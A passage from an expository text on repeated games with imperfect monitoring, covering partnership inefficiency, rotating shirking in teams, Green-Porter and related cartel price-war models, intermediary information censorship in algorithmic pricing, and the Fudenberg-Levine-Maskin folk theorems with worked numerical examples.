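Occasional defection raised payoffs in the game from the previous section whose bad signal has probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. In the running example, by contrast, partner 2's lapses make partner 1's defections harder to detect. Suppose partner 2 cooperates with probability η. The bad signal then has probability 0.4 − 0.3η if partner 1 cooperates and 0.6 − 0.2η if partner 1 defects. The likelihood ratio is 4 when η = 1 and falls to 1.5 as η goes to 0.

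A partner who randomises is indifferent between the two actions, so the payoff from cooperating equals the equilibrium payoff. Partner 1 gets 3η − 1 today from cooperating, and the loss formula gives a limit of

3η − 1 − (0.4 − 0.3η)/(0.2 + 0.1η).

This is 5/3 at η = 1 and 1.46 at η = 0.95. It rises with η throughout, because a more reliable partner 2 raises today's payoff and improves detection. The same holds for partner 2, so the total is highest when both cooperate for certain. If one partner defects for certain, today's total is at most 2, as before.

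Kobayashi and colleagues proved that mixing cannot beat the limit in any of their partnerships with complementary efforts, meaning that the two partners together raise the chance of success by at least the sum of what each adds alone. The signal in the running example has this property, since one cooperator adds 0.2 to the probability of the good signal and two add 0.5. The game where mixing helped does not, since one cooperator adds 0.7 and two add only 0.8. All of these limits apply to public strategies only. In *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, Obara (2000) built an equilibrium in private strategies that beats the best symmetric PPE in a two-action version of the 1986 partnership.

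### The partnership of Radner, Myerson and Maskin

In 1985, Radner showed that a patient principal and agent, such as an employer and a worker whose effort the employer cannot see, can get as close to efficiency as they like, just as players who see each other's actions can. The example he and his colleagues published in 1986 was the first sign that this might not hold for two partners who both work unobserved.

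Partners 1 and 2 choose efforts a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0. Their venture succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, capped at 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, failure is worth 0, and effort lowers partner i's payoff by q × aᵢ², where q is a fixed number. The partners see only whether the venture succeeded.

In a single period, a partner who adds a little effort gains 1 and loses 2qa for each unit of added success probability. Each therefore chooses a = 1/(2q) whatever the other does, and when both do so, each gets 3/(4q). The added success also benefits the other partner, so the best symmetric effort is twice as high, 1/q, and gives each partner 1/q as long as q is at least 2. At q = 2.8, the equilibrium effort is 0.179 and gives each partner 0.268, while the efficient effort is 0.357 and gives each 0.357.

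Now suppose the partners want an effort above 1/(2q) in the repeated game. Each unit of effort costs 2qa at the margin and brings in only 1 directly, so future payoffs must supply the remaining 2qa − 1. This requires a gap of (1 − δ)(2qa − 1)/δ between the continuation payoffs after success and after failure. Failures occur with probability 1 − 2a, and the continuation payoff after a success cannot exceed the best equilibrium payoff. By the same steps as in the running example, each partner gets at most

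2a − qa² − (1 − 2a)(2qa − 1) = 1 − 2qa + 3qa².

The table gives the values at q = 2.8.

| Effort of each partner | Probability of failure | Payoff before punishments | Cost of punishments | Payoff after punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.179 (single-period equilibrium) | 0.643 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.268 |
| 0.357 (efficient) | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.071 |
| 0.45 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.152 | 0.181 |
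| 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

The efficient effort is close to the worst choice because more than a quarter of periods end in failure even when both partners exert the required effort, and each failure has to be punished. The expression 1 − 2qa + 3qa² is a parabola that opens upward, so its maximum is at one end of the range, either the single-period effort or 1/2.

At an effort of 1/2 each, success is certain, so a failure means that somebody shirked. The partners can't tell who did, so the punishment still falls on both, but they never have to carry it out. The likelihood ratio in the loss formula is infinite. The inefficiency comes from overwork. Compared with the efficient point, each partner's effort cost is 0.343 higher but expected income is only 0.286 higher, so each gets a payoff of 0.300 instead of 0.357.

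The equilibrium is a grim trigger plan in which both partners put in effort 1/2 until the first failure and the single-period effort forever after. It works only if the partners are patient, because a drop in payoff from 0.300 to 0.268 is a mild punishment. For q between 1 and 3, δ must be at least 4q/(3q + 3), which is 56/57, or about 0.982, at q = 2.8.

Radner and colleagues also checked whether unequal efforts could do better. Unequal efforts cannot raise the total payoff, because costs rise with the square of effort, so an equal split minimizes the total cost of reaching any given chance of success.

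How much repetition helps depends on q. If q is between 1 and 2, efforts of 1/2 are efficient, and patient partners lose nothing. If q is between 2 and 3, they do better than in a single period but get less than 1/q each. If q is 3 or above, overwork is so burdensome that the best total in the repeated game is the same as in a single period.

These comparisons concern the symmetric efficient point. Other efficient points favour one partner and have lower totals, because the marginal cost of effort rises. At the most lopsided efficient point that gives neither partner less than 0, one partner gets 0 and the other gets 27/(16q), an average of 27/(32q). At q = 2.8 this average is 0.3013, just above the limit of 0.300 on the average in every equilibrium. Radner and colleagues showed that for every q between 2 + √(5/8), about 2.79, and 3, a straight line separates all equilibrium payoffs from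 the whole efficient frontier. The gap does not shrink as δ approaches 1. For q between 2 and 2.79, equilibria still cannot reach the symmetric efficient point, but a limit on the total no longer rules out the most lopsided ones. At q = 2.5, equilibria can reach a total of 0.75, while the most lopsided efficient point has a total of 0.675.

The published proof covers only pure strategies. Radner and colleagues state that the result extends to mixed strategies but omit the argument because it is lengthy. Kobayashi and colleagues include mixed actions in their proof, but their partners choose between working and shirking, so the proof does not supply the missing argument for continuous effort.

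### The jump at zero discounting

The limit of 0.300 applies at every δ below 1 but disappears if the partners do not discount at all. In *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, Radner (1986) showed that partners who care only about their long-run average payoff can sustain efficient efforts as a Nash equilibrium, even though they see only the outcomes. Without discounting, the best symmetric payoff at q = 2.8 therefore jumps from 0.300 to 0.357.

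Partners who care only about their long-run average payoffs gain nothing by shirking for a week or a year, so a plan only has to deter each of them from shirking in a lasting share of all periods. Shirking that often raises the failure rate. Failures occur in 28.6 percent of periods when both partners choose the efficient efforts, and in 46.4 percent when one partner always falls back to the single-period effort. Over a long enough record, such a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the partners can wait for strong evidence and almost never punish by mistake.

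Partners who discount the future even slightly gain from shirking in a single period. If they agreed to wait for strong evidence before punishing, each would watch the count of failures and work less whenever one more failure was unlikely to matter. To keep them working at the efficient level, every failure has to be punished, and the punishments lower payoffs by 0.286 per period.

This makes the no-discounting case a poor guide to very patient players in this game. Real partners discount at least a little, so the results for δ near 1 are the relevant ones.

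### Hidden effort on one side or on both

Radner and colleagues explained informally why their partnership differs from the relationship between an employer and a worker. If nobody can see a player's effort, the others must both punish that player after bad outcomes and reward the player after good ones, so that the payoffs average out to the intended level.

Suppose the partners in the running example aim for a payoff of 2 each at δ = 0.9. Each partner's continuation payoff must average 2 and be 0.37 higher after a good signal than after a bad one, so it must be 2.037 after a good signal and 1.667 after a bad one. The total after a good signal is then 4.07, which exceeds the game's maximum of 4. More patience makes the excess smaller, but the excess recurs in every period of a longer future. If the partners delivered the whole reward in the next period, each would need about a third of a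 unit more than 2 in that period, however patient they were.

If only one player's effort is hidden, as with a worker and an employer, that player's reward can come out of the other's payoff. The employer gets less after a good outcome and more after a bad one. The worker can see what the employer does, so these changes do not tempt the employer to cheat. The players' payoffs can stay on or near the efficient frontier. In the 1986 partnership, moving 0.01 from one partner to the other along the frontier lowers their combined payoff by only 0.00014. This loss shrinks with the square of the amount moved, so it becomes negligible when patient players need only small transfers.

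The explanation is correct for this game but does not cover every game in which both sides' effort is hidden. If there were a separate signal about each partner, one partner's reward could come out of the other's payoff. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, traced the efficiency loss in the 1986 example to having many possible efforts but only two possible outcomes, so that many different pairs of efforts give the same chance of success.

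### Teams that can let somebody shirk

The loss in these examples may arise only because efficiency requires everybody to work at once. When everybody works and there is a single signal, the team has nobody left to receive what the suspects lose. *Optimal Shirking in Teams* (Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi, 2009) examines what happens when one member is allowed to shirk.

The team has n identical members, each of whom either works at cost c or shirks. Success is worth x to each member. In the plan, one member shirks while the others work. After a failure, the same member keeps the privilege of shirking. After a success, that member goes back to work, and a lottery among the others decides who may shirk next. The workers therefore want success for the chance to shirk as well as for the income. Punishment never lowers the team's total payoff, because when one member loses the privilege, another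 gains it.

For very patient members this plan is an equilibrium if

Δ × (x + c/(nπ)) > c,

where π is the chance of success when n − 1 members work and Δ is the amount by which each of them raises it. The term c/(nπ) is the value of a worker's chance at the privilege after a success. In the numerical example of Kobayashi and colleagues, four members each have an effort cost of 2 and get 63 from a success. The chance of success is 3 percent if nobody works and rises by 3 percentage points with each worker. Effort brings a worker 0.03 × 63 = 1.89 directly, which is less than its cost. The chance at the privilege is worth 4.17, and 0.03 × 67.17 = 2.015 just exceeds 2. The plan is an equilibrium from δ = 275/281, or 0.979, upward.

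| Arrangement | Team's total payoff |
|---|---|
| All four work, which no PPE can sustain | 29.80 |
| Three work and one shirks, in rotation | 24.24 |
| All four work, with collective punishment after failures | at most 17.33 |
| Nobody works | 7.56 |

Collective punishment does badly here because success is rare. One member's shirking raises the chance of failure only from 85 to 88 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1.035, and a shirker gains 0.11. The loss formula gives a loss of 0.11/0.035, or about 3.1 per member. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that under these conditions no PPE does better than rotating the privilege of shirking, and that exactly one member shirks after every history in every best equilibrium.

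They also asked whether the privileged member might sabotage the venture, since a failure extends the privilege. Sabotage is never worthwhile. In the example, a success is worth 63 to that member and the privilege at most 12.5.

Rotation still falls short of 29.80 because the fourth worker's effort adds more to the team's total than it costs. Suppose the fourth worker raised the chance of success by only half a percentage point. The extra effort would bring the team 1.26 and cost 2, so three workers would be the efficient number. The condition above depends only on the chances of success with two and three workers, which have not changed, so the same rotation is still an equilibrium. It now gives the team the efficient total of 24.24, even though the only signal is a success or failure that does not identify anyone.

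The partners in the running example cannot avoid the inefficiency this way, because they get only 2 in total when one works and the other shirks, less than the 10/3 they can reach by both working and accepting the false alarms.

Kobayashi, Sekiguchi and others later studied teams in which efficiency does not require everyone to work. According to *Repeated game analysis on long-term partnerships*, a summary in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, they found the necessary and sufficient condition for exact efficiency. When the condition fails, the team can still achieve approximate efficiency.

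## Cartel models in which the only signal is the market price

Firms in a cartel that restricts output face the same problem as the partners. Their signal is the market price, which can take many values, so the firms must choose how low it has to fall before they punish.

Economists used to interpret a sharp fall in price, followed later by a sharp recovery, as the collapse and repair of a cartel or a fight against a new entrant. Some concluded that authorities need not intervene in such markets, because competition was already emerging. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that these episodes can instead be part of a stable agreement that no firm breaks.

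### A trigger price and a war of fixed length

In Green and Porter's model, firms make identical products and secretly choose their outputs in each period. The market price is the price on the demand curve at their total output, multiplied by a random shock that averages 1 and that the firms never see. The firms agree on a restricted output, a trigger price and a price war length of T periods. If the price falls below the trigger, each firm produces its Cournot output, the equilibrium output of the one-period game, for the next T periods. The firms then return to the restricted output until the price next falls below the trigger.

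Let π be a firm's expected profit in a normal period, πᶜ its profit in a price war, and F the probability that the price falls below the trigger when everybody complies. The total discounted profit V from a normal period onward satisfies

V = π + δ(1 − F)V + F[(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)πᶜ + δᵀ⁺¹V].

Write S for δ + δ² + … + δᵀ, the discounted length of a war. The average profit v = (1 − δ)V is then

v = πᶜ + (π − πᶜ)/(1 + FS).

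The firms must also want to comply. Suppose one more unit of output would raise a firm's profit today at the rate m and raise the probability of a war at the rate F′. The incentive condition is

m = F′S(v − πᶜ).

The left side is the gain from a little extra output, and the right side is the added probability of a war multiplied by its discounted cost. Combining the two equations gives π − v = m × F/F′, which is the loss formula from the worked examples, adapted to small deviations. Wars cost the firms more when cheating is more tempting and when extra output raises the probability of a war by a smaller proportion.

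In a numerical example, two firms have no production costs and face an expected price of 120 minus their total output. Each firm earns 1,800 per period at the joint-monopoly output of 30 each, and 1,600 at the Cournot output of 40 each. The discount factor δ is 0.95, and the shock follows a Fréchet distribution with shape parameter 10 and a standard deviation of 0.14. For each output and price-war length, the table uses the trigger price that satisfies the incentive condition with the lowest risk of a price war.

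| Length of war | Output per firm | Trigger price | Chance of war per period | Profit in a normal period | Average profit | Average profit from the start of a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 33 | 45.9 | 7.2% | 1,782 | 1,739 | 1,707 |
| 10 periods | 30 | 50.7 | 6.4% | 1,800 | 1,735 | 1,681 |
| 10 periods | 32 | 46.4 | 3.4% | 1,792 | 1,752 | 1,691 |
| Permanent | 30 | 48.6 | 1.4% | 1,800 | 1,758 | 1,600 |
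| Permanent | 31.5 | 45.8 | 1.0% | 1,796 | 1,764 | 1,600 |

The firms do better by producing more than the joint-monopoly output in normal periods, giving up some profit then to make price wars rarer or shorter. Near the joint-monopoly output, joint profit hardly changes, so going from 30 to 31 units each lowers a firm's profit only from 1,800 to 1,798. The temptation m falls much faster, from 30 to 27, because each firm is already closer to the output it would choose for itself. A smaller threat is then enough to deter cheating, so the firms can lower the trigger price and have fewer price wars. In a companion paper published in 1983, Robert Porter proved that identical firms produce more than the joint-monopoly output when they choose the trigger price and the length of price wars to maximise profit.

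Like the partners, the firms carry out punishments although they all know that nobody has cheated. In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, the firms see the price weekly, it has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger each week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one price war a year, always caused by weak demand.

### Harsher punishments after fewer prices

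In the table, longer wars go with higher average profits. Porter also found that a permanent war is often optimal among plans of this type, according to David Pearce's 1992 survey, as quoted in the blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010). A longer war lets the firms lower the trigger, and very low prices are better evidence of overproduction than moderately low ones. At an output of 30 with ten-period wars, extra output raises the chance of war at a proportional rate of 46 percent per unit. With permanent wars and the lower trigger, the rate is 71 percent. The advantage of longer wars depends on the distribution of the shock. If the shock were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, the proportional rate would be the same at every trigger, and lowering the trigger would not reduce the loss.

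In Green and Porter's model, firms in a price war always produce the Cournot output, and the war lasts a fixed time. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, dropped both restrictions and looked for the best strongly symmetric equilibria, in which all firms act alike after every history. They found that two outputs and two sets of prices are enough to describe such an equilibrium. The firms begin in a good regime with restricted output and stay there as long as the price falls in the first set. Otherwise they switch to a severe regime with a different output and stay there as long as the price falls in the second set. Continuation payoffs are therefore always the best or the worst available, an early case of the bang-bang property.

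In Green and Porter's equilibrium, firms need no extra incentive to carry out a price war, because they produce Cournot output during it, which is each firm's best choice when the others do the same. In a price war harsher than Cournot, each firm produces more than it would like and is tempted to cut back, which would raise the price. When low prices indicate high output, a high price therefore suggests that a firm has cut back, so the firms return to the cooperative regime only after a sufficiently low price and continue the war after a higher one. The war has no fixed length, and it can end when the price is at its lowest.

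A harsher punishment lets the firms use a lower trigger price. If the firms in the example could threaten a regime worth 1,400 each instead of 1,600, their average profit would rise from 1,764 to about 1,770, and they would leave the good regime about once in 260 periods instead of once in 98. The gain is small because the threat of a permanent Cournot war already keeps average profit within 36 of the joint-monopoly level.

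### Why the punishment falls on every firm

The market price is an anonymous signal. If all firms produce the same amount, ten extra units from any firm change the price distribution in the same way. As with the partners, the firms can't deter everyone from overproducing just by dividing a constant total differently after different signals, so they must destroy value at some prices.

Strong symmetry, the second restriction, requires all firms to have the same continuation payoff after every price. It rules out transfers of future payoffs between firms and periods in which firms take different roles. Fudenberg and colleagues later showed that patient players can avoid most of the loss in many games by using strategies that allow these, and Levin notes that they attributed the inefficiency in these two cartel models to the limited set of strategies.

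Green and Porter defend the restriction to strongly symmetric equilibria by describing industries in which firms choose only output, sell identical products and cannot divide the market by region, so they cannot single out a suspect. If firms had separate territories, poaching would be visible, and if they took turns winning contracts, so would a low bid out of turn, so these cartels would never need price wars. *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2004) similarly considers strongly symmetric equilibria appropriate when a firm cannot identify the behaviour of any individual rival. *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Demougin and Fishman) shows that, under a technical assumption, side payments that add up to zero can support the efficient cartel outcome when products differ and each has its own price.

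### Why fight when everyone knows that nobody cheated?

After a low price, each firm in the example knows that the other produced 31.5 as agreed. If they ignored the low price and carried on with the agreement, each would expect an average profit of 1,764, compared with 1,600 in the permanent price war. Green and Porter think that firms need an explicit agreement to set up a plan this complex, and firms that met to write the plan can presumably meet again to suspend it.

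Green and Porter reply that "everyone understands the incentive properties of equilibrium". If the firms did not fight after low prices, restricting output would no longer be in each firm's interest. A firm that expected no fight would respond to its rival's 31.5 units by producing 44.25. A firm also cannot gain by being the only one that refuses to fight. This reply explains why the threat is necessary and why no firm abandons it alone, but not why the firms could not abandon it together once the low price has arrived.

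A strict test for renegotiation would reject any equilibrium in which all players prefer one later situation to another. In a strongly symmetric equilibrium, the firms always earn equal amounts and so agree on which situation is better. Such an equilibrium therefore passes only if it gives the same payoff after every price. But then nothing deters overproduction, so only the one-period equilibrium survives and the firms gain nothing from repetition.

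Pearce proposed a milder test in a 1987 paper on renegotiation-proof equilibria. Firms abandon a punishment only if they can switch to another self-enforcing plan that never leaves them as badly off. Pearce reasoned that a cartel that forgives today's accident still needs a threat for tomorrow, and should not expect to carry out tomorrow a punishment it rejects today. In the example, the permanent war fails this test because firms never get less than 1,707 under the plan with five-period wars. Among plans with Cournot wars, five periods gives the highest payoff at the start of a war. This length lowers the average profit at the outset from 1,764 to 1,739 and makes wars seven times as frequent. The possibility of renegotiation thus favours short, mild wars over the long ones favoured by Porter's calculation.

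Transfers also avoid the difficulty. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied cartels whose members see one another's sales but not their prices. In their class of games, symmetric punishments cannot sustain any collusion, but firms can sustain it if those that sold too much compensate those that sold too little. Cancelling these payments would hurt the recipients, so the firms have no common interest in doing so.

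All the plans in the table are equilibria, and so is producing 40 units each forever. Green and Porter prove that stable collusion can produce price wars even when no firm cheats. They don't prove that firms in such a market will collude, and they say that theirs is not the only collusive equilibrium. Porter, and Abreu and colleagues, select the most profitable equilibrium in the class they consider, which assumes that the firms can find it and agree on it. The prices an economist should expect to see depend on which equilibrium is selected. A permanent war happens once, wars of fixed length recur, and wars that end after a price test have irregular lengths. A test of these models on railway data is therefore a test of the mechanism and the assumed plan jointly.

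### How much information a cartel would want

A cartel can earn more when the price is a more precise signal. In the example, halving the standard deviation of the shock to 0.07 raises the best average profit with permanent price wars from 1,764 to about 1,784. Kandori proved in 1992 that a more informative public signal never shrinks the set of PPE payoffs when the players have a public lottery, because they can add noise to a precise signal and treat it like a vague one. Where the signal is too weak for any collusion, firms might buy a better one. In Sanktjohanser (2020), *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game*, a self-interested monitor offers to observe the firms with a chosen precision for a fee. Collusive equilibria then exist if monitoring is cheap, but in the equilibria the monitor prefers, more patient firms earn less.

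Several real cartels nevertheless deliberately limited what their members knew about each other's sales. Members of the European isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so they learned the total but not each other's figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain that such information could help a firm cheat. In their model, each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others'. A firm notices at once if another enters its home market, so it does not need its rivals' sales figures to detect cheating, but those figures would show it which foreign markets have strong demand and are worth invading.

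In one example, ten firms sell in ten markets, and in any period half of the markets have strong demand and half have weak demand. If market conditions persist from one period to the next with probability 0.9, a firm that knows every firm's price and sales can gain at most about 12.7 by invading the other markets. A firm that knows only the industry total has to guess which markets are strong, so it can gain at most about 10.4. Keeping the figures private therefore lets less patient firms sustain the agreement. Kandori's result does not apply because each firm also has private information, and the firms cannot force one another to ignore it.

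Information about demand can be harmful even if every firm receives the same information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model firms that see one another's prices but not the current state of demand. An intermediary, such as a company that supplies pricing software, observes demand and decides what to tell all of them before they set prices. The firm with the lowest price gets the whole market, so a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of today's industry profit and loses its share of future profits. With n firms and an average industry profit of V, undercutting does not pay as long as today's industry profit is at most

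δV/((1 − δ)(n − 1)).

This limit matters most when demand is high, because a firm can then gain more by undercutting the others. Rotemberg and Saloner showed in 1986 that if firms can see demand, they may have to lower their prices in booms to remove this temptation. The intermediary can reduce the temptation with less loss of profit by hiding how high demand is in a boom. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the best policy for the firms is upper censorship, in which the intermediary reveals demand when it is below a cutoff and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. The firms charge the monopoly price given what they know, so they charge the same price at every demand level above the cutoff.

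*Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) uses a two-state version in which booms and slumps are equally likely. Buyers demand 10 minus the price in a boom and 6 minus the price in a slump. With only two states, the intermediary censors by sometimes reporting a slump as a boom. The table shows the most that two firms can earn together at δ = 0.55.

| What the intermediary reveals | Price in a slump | Price in a boom | Average industry profit |
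|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 1.70 | 11.6 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 16.0 |
| Slumps, about two times in three | 3 if revealed, otherwise 4.49 | 4.49 | 16.5 |

Full information is worst for these firms because it forces them to charge less in booms than in slumps. Under censorship they sometimes charge too much in a slump, but they can keep the price high in every boom. Full information would be best only if the firms were patient enough to charge the monopoly price of 5 in booms, which requires a δ of at least 0.595.

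Green and Porter's price signal arrives after firms have acted and helps reveal cheating, whereas a demand report arrives beforehand and shows when cheating would be most profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky also point out that both models can produce prices that fall when demand is weak, so this pattern alone does not show that firms are punishing one another. In Green and Porter's model, prices fall after weak demand because a price war starts, whereas with censorship they fall because firms have learned that demand is weak, and the firms still charge the monopoly price.

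Sugaya and Wolitzky's main application is RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords and withholds the detailed data behind its recommendations. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that RealPage withholds the data to stop landlords undercutting one another, and the reason given in the court documents is antitrust risk. A bidding ring in Kumatori, Japan, fits the theory more closely. When the ring bid on its largest project, its director collected the detailed project plans from the bidders, which made it harder for a defector to estimate the costs. The members understood this as a precaution against defection.

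Like Porter and Abreu and colleagues, Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that the firms play the most profitable equilibrium in the class under study. Wang and Ye replaced the firms with simulated pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error. Censorship still allowed higher profits than full disclosure. Contrary to the theory, however, impatient algorithms earned more under full disclosure of demand than under no disclosure, while patient ones earned less.

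## Theorems on when patient players recover efficiency

The partners in the running example lose payoffs to false alarms, and the cartel loses profit to price wars, because a single signal gives no evidence about who deviated. Fudenberg and colleagues proved in 1994 that patient players can avoid almost all of this loss if the signal gives even weak evidence about who deviated.

### One good signal and two bad ones

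Suppose the good signal is as likely as before, but there are now two different bad signals.

| Who defects | Good | Bad 1 | Bad 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Player 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Player 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Bad 1 is six times as likely when player 1 defects as when nobody does, and twice as likely when player 2 defects. It is evidence against both partners, but stronger evidence against player 1.

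The partners can now agree that after bad 1, player 1 gives up an amount x of average future payoff and player 2 gains x. After bad 2, they do the reverse. If player 1 defects, the chance of having to pay rises by 0.25 and the chance of being paid rises by 0.05, so player 1 expects to lose 0.2x. This deters a defection that gains 1 − δ today if

x = (1 − δ)/(0.2δ),

which is 0.556 at δ = 0.9. The same calculation holds for player 2. With a single bad signal, a transfer to player 2 gave player 2 a reason to shirk. Here player 2 still benefits from bad 1, but shirking makes bad 2 more likely by a larger amount.

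If both cooperate, each partner pays in 5 percent of periods and receives in another 5 percent, so the expected transfer is zero. Bad signals still occur by chance in 10 percent of periods, but they no longer lower the partners' expected payoffs.

The partners still cannot get exactly 2 each. The payoff pair (2, 2) is a corner of the feasible set, and every other feasible pair has a lower total. To favour player 2, the partners need periods in which only player 2 defects, which lowers the total in those periods from 4 to 2. The highest feasible total therefore falls by half a unit for each unit of difference between the two payoffs.

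This puts an upper limit on what the partners can get. Let V be the highest total payoff in any PPE without randomised actions, and let S be the average total that the partners can expect after the two bad signals. Adding the two incentive constraints and using the limit on lopsided payoffs gives

S ≤ [0.3V + 1.6 − 2(1 − δ)/δ] / 0.7,

and the value equation gives V ≤ 4(1 − δ) + δ(0.9V + 0.1S). Together, these imply that each partner gets at most 1.906 on average at δ = 0.9 and 1.979 at δ = 0.99. With a single bad signal the limit was 1.667 at every δ. More patient partners need smaller transfers, so they can stay closer to the corner, and the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues guarantees that they can get as close to it as they like when δ is near enough to 1.

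### Rank conditions

The theorem uses matrices of signal probabilities to state what the signal must reveal. Each row of the table below gives the probabilities when one partner takes the named action and the other cooperates. The left half is for the new game and the right half is for the original running example.

| | Good | Bad 1 | Bad 2 | Good (original) | Bad (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
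| Player 1 cooperates | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Player 1 defects | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Player 2 cooperates | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Player 2 defects | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the remaining rows. **Individual full rank** holds for a player if none of that player's rows is a weighted sum of the others, so the rank equals the number of the player's actions. It holds for both partners in both games. It would fail if player 1 had a third action, half effort, with probabilities 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075. This row is the average of the rows for working and shirking, so nobody could distinguish half effort from tossing a coin between the two.

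**Pairwise identifiability** is a condition on the matrix formed by stacking two players' rows. The row for everybody following the plan appears twice, so the rank of this matrix is at most the sum of the players' separate ranks minus one. Pairwise identifiability holds if the rank reaches this maximum. In the new game, the separate ranks are both 2 and the stacked rank is 3, so it holds. In the original game, the stacked rank is only 2 because the two defections produce the same row, so it fails.

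**Pairwise full rank** combines the two conditions, so the rank of the stacked matrix equals the two players' total number of actions minus one. A matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of columns, which here is the number of signals, so two players with two actions each need at least three signals. The condition therefore fails in the partnership game of Radner and colleagues, where partners choose among infinitely many efforts but see only success or failure.

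### Why the transfers cost almost nothing

Pairwise identifiability matters because it lets transfers between the partners provide incentives at any rate of exchange. Suppose the partners' promised future payoffs must lie on a given sloping line, so that when one loses, the other gains in a fixed proportion. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that if some promises can make a pair of pure actions incentive compatible, and pairwise identifiability holds at that pair, then promises on the line can do so too.

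Songzi Du later found an error in their proof of this step, and they published a corrected proof in an *Erratum*. Promises on the line could fail only if some weighted combination of both players' deviations offered a gain without changing the signal probabilities. Such a combination exists in the original running example because the two defections have identical effects on those probabilities. Under pairwise identifiability, the effects can cancel only if each player's own deviations cancel separately, and such deviations offer no gain because promises already worked without being restricted to the line.

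The promises must also stay inside a set of payoffs that equilibria can deliver. Suppose the partners in the three-signal game aim for 1.9 each, and all promises must stay inside a disc of radius 1 that lies in the feasible set and has (1.9, 1.9) as its upper right edge point. The partners get 2 each today, so the promises must average slightly less than 1.9, which moves them inward from the edge. The transfers move them sideways, which takes them toward the outside because the disc is curved.

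At δ = 0.99, the promised payoffs are on average 0.0014 inside the edge of the disc, but a sideways step of 0.071 moves them 0.0025 outward, so they land outside it. At δ = 0.995, the inward distance is 0.0007 and the outward distance is 0.0006, so they fit. The inward distance shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ and the outward distance in proportion to (1 − δ)², so the promised payoffs always fit once players are patient enough.

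Every other point on the edge needs a similar argument with suitable actions, such as mutual defection at the lower left. If the argument works at every point, the disc is self-generating, and every payoff in it is a PPE payoff. The argument fails at a corner, because a sideways step from there leaves the set, so the proof uses sets with smooth edges and covers payoffs strictly inside the feasible set.

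### Three folk theorems

A short blog memo, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), lists the three versions of the theorem with their conditions.

- If all combinations of pure actions are pairwise identifiable, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game.
- The same conclusion holds if at least one combination of actions, possibly randomised, has pairwise full rank.
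- If, in addition, all combinations of pure actions have individual full rank, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the guaranteed minimums.

The second version is a weak condition because it requires only one combination with pairwise full rank. One is enough because players can mix a small probability of it into whatever they would otherwise do. The rank of the stacked matrix depends on whether certain determinants are zero, and these determinants are polynomials in the mixing probabilities. A polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so combinations with pairwise full rank exist arbitrarily close to every other combination. With enough signals, at least one such combination exists for almost all signal probabilities.

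### An anonymous signal with three outcomes

Mixing can make one partner's deviations distinguishable from another's even when the signal is anonymous, for example when it has three possible outcomes whose probabilities depend only on the number of defectors.

| Number who defect | Good | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

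If both partners cooperate for certain, the two possible defections still have identical effects. But if player 2 instead defects with a small probability ε, a defection by player 1 sometimes coincides with one by player 2, while a defection by player 2 is always the only one. At ε = 0.05, the poor outcome has probability 0.115 if player 1 defects and 0.100 if player 2 does, and the middling outcome has probabilities 0.295 and 0.300, respectively.

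Poor outcomes are thus slightly stronger evidence against player 1, and middling ones against player 2. The transfers must deter player 1 from defecting and leave player 2 exactly indifferent, since player 2 would not randomise otherwise. Compared with what happens after a good outcome, player 2 must transfer

(3.125 + 1.25/ε)(1 − δ)/δ

to player 1 after a middling outcome, and player 1 must transfer

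(6.25/ε − 4.375)(1 − δ)/δ

to player 2 after a poor one. As the difference between the two defections is proportional to ε, the transfers grow like 1/ε.

| Player 2's chance of defecting (ε) | Total payoff per period | Transfer after a poor outcome, δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.90 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 3.98 | 6.27 | 0.62 | 0.062 |

A transfer of 6.27 is impossible, because neither partner can get more than 8/3 without pushing the other below the guaranteed minimum. But for any fixed ε the transfers become negligible as δ approaches 1, and the partners can then choose a smaller ε. Their total payoff therefore approaches 4.

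If the same partners always act alike, their best option is to punish themselves jointly after middling outcomes, which have a likelihood ratio of 6. By the loss formula, each partner then loses 1/5, so each gets at most 1.8, however patient they are.

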